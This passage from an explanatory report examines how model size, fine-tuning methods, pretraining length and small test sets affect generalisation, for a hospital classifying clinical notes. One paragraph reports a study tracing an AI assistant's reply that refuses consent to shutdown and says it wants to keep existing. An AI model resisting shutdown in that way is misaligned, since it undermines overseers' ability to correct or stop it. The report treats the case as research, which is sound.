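On all 209 tasks, two of Stekel's models beat a larger existing one by 4.9 and 5.9 points. On the 145 unseen tasks, Stekel claims only that they were at least as good as the larger model. The audit covered Stekel's own fine-tuning data, not the web text used to pretrain the underlying models, so the "unseen" tasks may not have been completely new. Experiments with invented concepts avoid this problem, which isn't possible with the hospital's notes.

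### Tracing answers to particular texts

Influence functions estimate how one training document affects a model's answer. Suppose the hospital's model correctly classifies a note that reads "patient denies chest pain". If the most influential documents were nearly identical clinical notes, the model may have relied on a memorised phrase. If film reviews and recipes that express absence in other words had a lot of influence, it is more plausible that the model used a general concept of absence.

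Retraining the model once for every document would take far too much compute, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximate the effect of adding a document *z*:

influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, and *L*(*z*) is the loss on the document. The gradient ∇ describes how a quantity changes as each weight changes, and *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. From right to left, ∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which training on the document would move the weights, *H*⁻¹ reduces the movement where it would seriously hurt performance on other text, and ∇*f* converts the resulting change in weights into a change in *f*.

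In an invented example with one weight, if ∇*L*(*z*) is −3, *H* is 6 and ∇*f* is 2, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. In a training set of a million documents, one extra copy of *z* would raise the answer's log-probability by about a millionth. Real models have billions of weights, and *H* has an entry for every pair of them, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

Grosse and colleagues compared models of different sizes. One case was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared short phrases with the reply but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts included a science-fiction scene in which a crew leaves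 the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. These shared few words with the reply but had similar themes. The researchers found the same trend in mathematics, programming and text in other languages.

This is some of the most direct evidence that larger models generalise more abstractly, but a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. A concept that worked the same way in every context shouldn't depend so much on the order of phrases.

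The method estimates the effect of small changes around the final weights, so it could miss the formation of a concept earlier in training. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data and considered only the MLP layers. They also used pretrained models, although the reply came from a model with further training. Thematic similarity doesn't prove that the model learned a reusable concept, and they think that replies like this one mostly imitate similar behaviour in the training text.

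A later study appears to disagree about the effect of model size. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test usually did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, though the relationship was weaker on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. In image models, the training images that most helped or harmed a prediction also overlapped across model sizes.

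For language, Khaddaj and colleagues measured whether a change of dataset helps small and large models alike, while Grosse and colleagues looked at which texts influence a particular answer. A collection of medical articles could help a small model learn common phrases and a large one learn how symptoms relate. Khaddaj and colleagues' largest language model was also smaller than either model in the shutdown example, so their results don't cover the range of sizes where Grosse and colleagues saw the change. The image results from Khaddaj and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a general shift towards abstraction, but the estimates were rough, with predicted and actual effects on ImageNet correlating at only about 0.2.

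### New proofs as evidence

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, whose main proof came from an internal Anthropic model. They simplified and strengthened the proof. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the exponent couldn't be lowered below 2, but the new method lowers it to 1.9992.

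This rules out the simplest form of contamination. The training data couldn't have contained a published proof, and much of the relevant literature assumed that the result was false. Rewording the questions undid the performance of small models that had memorised MATH, but it wouldn't undo this achievement. To produce such a proof, a model must combine or extend what it has learned rather than just copy a solution.

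The proof doesn't show whether the model drew on a general concept, combined familiar techniques in a new way, or searched at length with many failed attempts. Even if no proof had been published before, some of the important ideas may have come from elsewhere. In September 2026, *Live Science* reported a dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Searching public text can't settle such a dispute, because the work in question was unpublished.

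It is also unclear how much of the ability came from pretraining. Developers now give leading models a lot of further training, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. That training could teach new methods or make a model better at using concepts it already had, and a finished proof looks the same in both cases. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same further training to several sizes of one pretrained model and to versions without pretraining, then test them all on problems that were still unsolved when the training ended. Even then, the results would come from a subject the models had practised heavily, so they might not apply to the hospital, which has only 200 labelled notes.

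## Fine-tuning on little data: what is kept and what is lost

Even if the hospital's model represents denial perfectly, training it on 200 notes could damage that representation. Fine-tuning rewards only correct answers on those notes, so it can change features in ways that make the model worse elsewhere, and emergent misalignment is an extreme case of this. The damage depends on which weights the hospital trains, how the model was prepared and how varied the training examples are.

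### How fine-tuning damages good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) traces the damage to the way full fine-tuning usually starts. Researchers add an output layer with random or zero weights to the pretrained network, then train everything together. The errors are large at first, and training reduces them by changing both the output layer and the pretrained features, even if those features were already right.

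Suppose a model has one feature for absence, which responds with a strength of 1 to both "denies" and "no evidence of". The correct output for either phrase is 2, so an output weight of 2 would be correct for both. But the hospital's labelled notes all use "denies". If the output weight starts at 0 and the whole model is trained in tiny steps, the output weight ends at about 1.25 and the feature's response to "denies" rises to 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model's output is correct for every training note. The phrase "no evidence of" never appeared in training, so the feature's response to it is still 1, and the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

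A lower learning rate wouldn't help, since the steps in this example are already tiny. Stopping early wouldn't help either, because the output weight never rises above 1.25 during training. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the training data leave out some input directions, a linear probe makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs, but full fine-tuning from a random output layer does.

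Their remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the first stage sets the output weight to 2, which leaves no error, so the second stage does not change the feature. If the features were imperfect, the second stage could still improve them, but it would start from much smaller errors.

They tested the three methods on image datasets. In one case, the networks were trained on sketches and then tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same objects. The table shows average accuracy on six familiar test sets and ten unfamiliar ones.

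| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets. The other two closely resembled the training data. Full fine-tuning still scored lower than the probe, 61.3% against 67.1%, when the researchers used the unfamiliar data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning.

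The evidence that training the output layer first helps is stronger than the evidence for exactly why it helps. In the linear theory, fine-tuning changes features only along directions present in the training data. In a real network trained to classify animals, however, full fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188). Some movement is expected, because unfamiliar images share many properties with familiar ones. Training the output layer first reduced both movements by a factor of about 17 to 19.

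All of these training sets had roughly 20,000 examples or more, so the damage isn't limited to small datasets. With very few examples, a probe also has the advantage of fitting fewer weights. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which a probe could outperform full fine-tuning even on familiar data when examples were scarce. In that work, full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The hospital could be above or below that threshold, and would be below it if only 20 of its 200 notes describe chest pain.

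A probe is also a poor choice when the pretrained features don't suit the task. With features from a weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better than the probe even on unfamiliar images. In *OmniRAS* (2026), which adapted video models to robot-assisted surgery, results with frozen features were mixed, while training part of the network brought larger and more consistent gains. But the extra training on surgical video before those tests lowered one checkpoint's score on a test of general video by 6.45 points compared with the original model.

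### Why the benefit of size depends on the method

If full fine-tuning overwrites useful features, a larger model could lose the advantage it gained in pretraining. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) studied how model size affects three ways of adapting a model. The task was to translate sentences into formal commands, and the tests used new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might have seen "she", "loves" and "the dog" separately in training but never together.

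With full fine-tuning, larger models generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse, except on one of the four datasets. The tests used T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion. On the T5 models, the researchers also tried prompt tuning, which freezes all the pretrained weights and trains only a short list of vectors placed before the input. Larger models benefited more from prompt tuning than from full fine-tuning, and prompt tuning sometimes gave the better result at the same size.

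In-context learning improved steadily as PaLM models grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters. But on most tests, even the largest PaLM model did worse with examples in its prompt than a much smaller fine-tuned model. A developer may therefore find that using a larger model improves in-context learning more than fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning scores higher.

The mistakes suggest why size didn't help after full fine-tuning. Larger models produced fewer commands with unbalanced brackets, so they had learned the format better. But they were more likely to repeat a whole command from the training data, or to use only one of the two skills a request needed. When asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 model correctly looked up the team's members as attendees, but the largest titled the meeting "Team Meeting". Qiu and colleagues didn't see this trend with prompt tuning or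 in-context learning, which change few weights or none.

This fits the account of damaged features, but the researchers didn't measure the features. Larger models might instead have memorised the training commands more easily. An and colleagues' grammar experiment gives some evidence that the ability was there but unused, because T5-Large beat T5-Base only after both had trained on the grammar with different words.

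Model size also made no difference to fine-tuning in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with invented languages, probably because every model was already close to the best possible score. Qiu and colleagues' models, by contrast, were often far from perfect.

Ghosh and colleagues gave fine-tuning and in-context learning the same examples, up to 1,024 strings, and compared each method at its best setting. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the training language. On other languages the two did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. In-context learning, unlike fine-tuning, was also sensitive to which symbols the language used. On MNLI, a public dataset of sentence pairs, fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar data, as an earlier study had found. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that public datasets give misleading comparisons because some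 models have already seen the test items.

If scores after fine-tuning don't rise with model size, the larger models may still have learned more reusable concepts, but then lost them, failed to use them or already scored as high as the test allows. The Psych-101 study, which used adapters and millions of examples, found that larger models kept most of their advantage on new experiments. The hospital would have to compare model sizes using its intended fine-tuning method, and on notes that differ from its training notes.

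### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

The damage can also depend on how long pretraining lasted. Springer and colleagues compared OLMo-1B checkpoints and found that, after fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall results fell to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

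Those checkpoints came from different points in one training run, so they also differed in their final learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, finishing each run in the same way. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models pretrained on more tokens, as did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. At first, extra pretraining improved the models faster than it made them fragile, but eventually the harm outweighed the improvement.

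A lower learning rate limits the damage but can prevent the model from learning the new task. The researchers therefore chose the best learning rate for each new task and repeated the comparison on six datasets, using a model with 30 million parameters. Very long pretraining eventually worsened predictions on the new task for two of the datasets, and worsened predictions of ordinary web text, a measure of general ability, for four.

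They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the pretraining loss by σ². If someone then adds noise to the weights, having that feature costs *c*σ, where *c* grows with the amount of noise and the width of the network. The net change in loss is

(*c* − σ) × σ.

With *c* = 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers a noisy network's loss by 6, and one of strength 2 lowers it by 2, but one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Since pretraining learns the strongest features first, it eventually reaches features so weak that they raise this loss.

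Fine-tuning also raises the pretraining loss when the new task needs a feature at a different strength. Suppose a feature has strength 1 after pretraining and the new task needs strength 3. Learning the feature reduced the pretraining loss by 1² = 1, but changing its strength to 3 raises that loss by (3 − 1)² = 4. A network that never learned the feature would avoid this increase, because in this theory a missing feature stays missing during fine-tuning.

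That assumption limits what the theory can explain. It accounts for forgetting, but a network without the feature couldn't use it for the new task either. Boursier and Flammarion also proved that fine-tuning can find a missing feature if the network has a spare neuron. Huang and colleagues' work suggests that larger models' advantage lies in rare features. The theory raises the possibility that these may be among the last features that pretraining learns and the first that help too little to be worth keeping. No one has tested this directly.

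The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such harm, but it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. The problem might appear in larger models only after they are trained on more data, or it might never appear at the amounts of data that developers use.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested a way to reduce forgetting. They pretrained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on web text, trained them on one subject, such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. Some models also saw part of the music data during pretraining. When training on music continued until it stopped helping, these models predicted music about as well as the others, but they had forgotten less of it after the chemistry stage.

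The timing matters as well as the amount. In another experiment, every 135-million-parameter model saw each piece of music data exactly once. Moving more of that data into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage, but better once it had trained on chemistry. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to a subject early forms separate features for it, which later training can leave unchanged. Without early exposure, the model has to learn the subject by adjusting features it also uses for other things. They prove this for a linear network much like the one Springer and colleagues used, but don't show that such features form in their language models.

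A developer who expects hospitals to fine-tune a model could mix clinical text into the training data early, but the hospital can't do this with a finished model. The experiment measured whether a skill survives later training, so it doesn't show that early mixing would raise the hospital's score on its own 200 notes.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Researchers can also compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts. Each part has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a strength, called a singular value. If fine-tuning mainly changes the singular values, the model may be reusing what it learned in pretraining.

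Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that fine-tuning left the leading singular vectors of the weight matrices almost unchanged in language and image models. When they replaced a fine-tuned language model's singular vectors with those from before fine-tuning, its performance barely changed. Swapping the top 30 singular vectors between models fine-tuned on different language tasks also did little harm, whereas replacing them with random vectors greatly reduced performance.

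These exchanges are weaker evidence of reuse than they seem, because putting an old direction back can't make much difference if fine-tuning hardly changed it. The random replacements show that the network needs its directions, but not that the new task depends on anything transferable in them. The researchers themselves attributed the stability mainly to fine-tuning making small changes compared with the existing weights. Raghu and colleagues had already shown in image networks that small changes can occur without useful features.

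In some cases the changes were large but pointed along the old directions, so fine-tuning strengthened what was already there. When the researchers fine-tuned on random labels, however, the directions changed substantially, so their stability seems to depend on the new task having some real structure.

Yu and colleagues also pretrained one design of image network on datasets of different sizes. After further training on a new task or new images, the networks pretrained on more data kept their leading directions better. This is compatible with the results of Springer and colleagues, who measured how much harm a change of a given size did, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how far the weights turned. More pretraining could make the weights turn less while making a change of a given size more harmful.

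The experiment varied the amount of data but not the size of the model. The researchers found no consistent link between how stable a model's directions were and how well it did on downstream tasks, though they think differences between fine-tuning methods may have hidden one. They also froze all the directions and let fine-tuning recombine only the 300 strongest parts in two layers. The model then scored 86.73 on a set of language tasks, compared with 88.25 for full fine-tuning, so most of the performance was available without new directions. But choosing parts of middle or low strength instead made only a modest difference, which makes it harder to argue that the strongest parts hold the reusable knowledge.

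### Skills that only seem to be lost

A fine-tuned model can fail on a new version of a task and still have the skill it needs. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on examples with correct answers, to train models on puzzles with the commands up, down, left and right. They then tested the models on ordinary puzzles and on puzzles where the prompt renamed the commands, such as A for up and B for down. A Qwen model solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles but none of those with renamed commands.

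When the researchers gave the model the renamed instructions but accepted the original commands as answers, it still solved 93% of the puzzles. It had stopped following instructions that had never changed during training. Earlier in fine-tuning, its answers had mostly used the commands named in the prompt, so training removed an ability it started with.

Renaming the commands with random words in every training example helped, as did including worked reasoning before each answer. The table gives the share of puzzles that the Qwen model solved.

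| Training | Original puzzles | Letters as commands | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, answers only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| Varied commands, answers only | 91% | 92% | 33% | 9% |
| Fixed commands, with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 57% | 28% |
| Varied commands, with reasoning | 100% | 97% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 36% | 10% |

Varied commands fixed the problem with instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with both, and combining the two worked best. Results on an arithmetic card game were similar, except that on five-card hands a Llama model did better with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, than with the best set of examples (37% against 23%).

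The comparison with reinforcement learning isn't entirely fair, because the worked reasoning came from another model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their test results, which probably inflates the scores. They tested two tasks and two base models, with about 4,000 training examples for Sokoban and 10,000 for the card game. Still, the effect of varied commands is too large for these problems to explain.

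If all 200 of the hospital's notes come with the same question and the same two labels, its model may learn to ignore the question. Varying the wording of the question would help and takes almost no work. A more varied set of notes would help more, but requires more labelling.

### How many labels a task needs

Whether 200 labelled examples are enough for fine-tuning depends on the task. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fully fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks in areas such as law, medicine and finance, using 50 to 5,000 examples. Performance on some tasks improved with only 50 examples, while on others it barely improved until the model had hundreds or thousands. The model's score on a task before fine-tuning didn't predict how many examples the task would need.

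Each task is summarised by the area under its learning curve. The vertical axis runs from the score before fine-tuning (0) to the best attainable score (1), taken to be human performance or the model's own best result, whichever is higher. The horizontal axis is the number of fine-tuning examples on a logarithmic scale. An area near 1 means that a few examples are enough to approach the best attainable score.

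To predict the area, they choose 32 examples about which the model is unsure, label them and calculate the change in weights that each would cause. If these changes point in similar directions, learning from one example should help with the others. For the Llama model, they predict

area = 0.310 + 0.545 × *s*,

where *s* is the median cosine between pairs of changes. They then assume that the learning curve has the form *x*ᵖ, where *x* is the position on the horizontal axis and *p* = (1 − area)/area.

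Suppose the hospital finds *s* = 0.21, the average over the 30 tasks. The predicted area is then 0.42 and *p* is about 1.36. If the axis runs from 1 example to 5,000, 200 notes would take the model a little over halfway from its starting score to its best, and about 1,400 would take it 80% of the way. The average error in the predicted area was 0.086, and an error of that size in either direction would put the 80% point anywhere from about 850 to 2,000 notes. The prediction is therefore precise enough to warn the hospital that 200 notes may be too few, but not to set an exact number.

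The method still saved a lot of labelling. For a target of 80%, labelling all 5,000 examples at once wasted an average of 3,209, while following the prediction wasted 748 and usually took one extra round of training. The formula must be refitted for each model, and it failed on two broad sets of exam questions, one of them medical, where the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples. Je and Raffel tested the method on three models of different sizes, but from different families, so the study doesn't show whether larger models need fewer labels.

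Stilz and colleagues adapted two image models, with 86 and 841 million parameters, to surgical video and called the result SURGE. Maier (2026) describes their preprint, *A Surgical Foundation Model Reveals Task-Dependent Label Efficiency*, in *Where More Labels Stop Helping*. Stilz's team froze the models and trained linear probes on between one labelled video and the full training set. The larger model averaged 72.23 on their main score and the smaller one 69.40, but the smaller model's 95% interval ran from 63.30 to 75.85, so the advantage of size is uncertain.

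The type of task mattered much more. When the larger model had to outline the objects in a prostate operation, it scored 76.68% after one labelled video and hardly improved after eight. When it had to identify which instrument was doing what to which tissue, it scored 20.30 after one video and about 38 after fourteen, and was still improving. One video contains many labelled frames, so even the easier task may have used far more than 200 labels.

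A probe has few weights to fit, so its scores might level off early on any task. When Stilz and colleagues trained more of the network to check this, scores rose but the learning curves kept their shape. Maier points out that the harder tasks also have more detailed labels, so a model might need more videos for them because there is more to learn, even if the underlying concepts are no more difficult.

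*VoxForge* (2026) compares two frozen networks for medical scans at different amounts of labelled data. In three of four comparisons, the new network's lead over the older one grew as labels became scarcer. On a set of heart scans, the new network scored 88.1 with a quarter of the labels, while the older network scored 88.2 with all of them. The growing lead is closer to Hernandez and colleagues' pattern with Python than to the EEG result, where the gain shrank with fewer labels. But neither network started from random weights, so the comparison shows which one is better to start from, not how much pretraining helps.

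When a larger released model needs fewer labels, its pretraining data may be part of the reason, since larger models tend to be pretrained on more data, as *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) notes.

### Why small tests mislead

A hospital with few notes to train on also has few to test on. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* test items is

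√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model with 80% accuracy is tested on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so it could easily score 74% or 86%. If the hospital trains on 150 of its notes and tests on the other 50, the standard error rises to 5.7 points.

Comparisons are even less certain. If a pretrained model's score and its from-scratch baseline each have an independent error of 4 points, the difference between them has an error of 5.7 points. To test whether a larger model transfers better, the hospital would have to compare two such differences, and the error across the four scores would be 8 points. In the invented results at the start, both models gained 12 points from pretraining, but their true gains could differ widely in either direction.

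Testing every model on the same notes reduces the standard error of the difference between them, because a note that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. But suppose the pretrained and from-scratch models disagree on 15 of 100 notes, with the pretrained one right on 10 of them and the other right on 5. The pretrained model's accuracy is then 5 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is still about 3.8 points.

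Fine-tuning with different random seeds gives different models, because the seed sets the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times. On satellite images from unfamiliar continents, full fine-tuning scored 32.0%, with a 90% interval of ±3.5 points. The probe scored 36.6% with almost no variation, since its training problem has a single best solution. Results also depend on which notes are labelled, and retraining on the same 200 notes with new seeds can't measure that variation.

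If the test set gives a score a standard error of 4 points and the seed adds a standard deviation of 3, a single run has a total error of 5 points. Averaging the scores of nine runs would cut the seed's part to 1 point, but the total would only fall to 4.1. To reduce it much further, clinicians would have to label more test notes.
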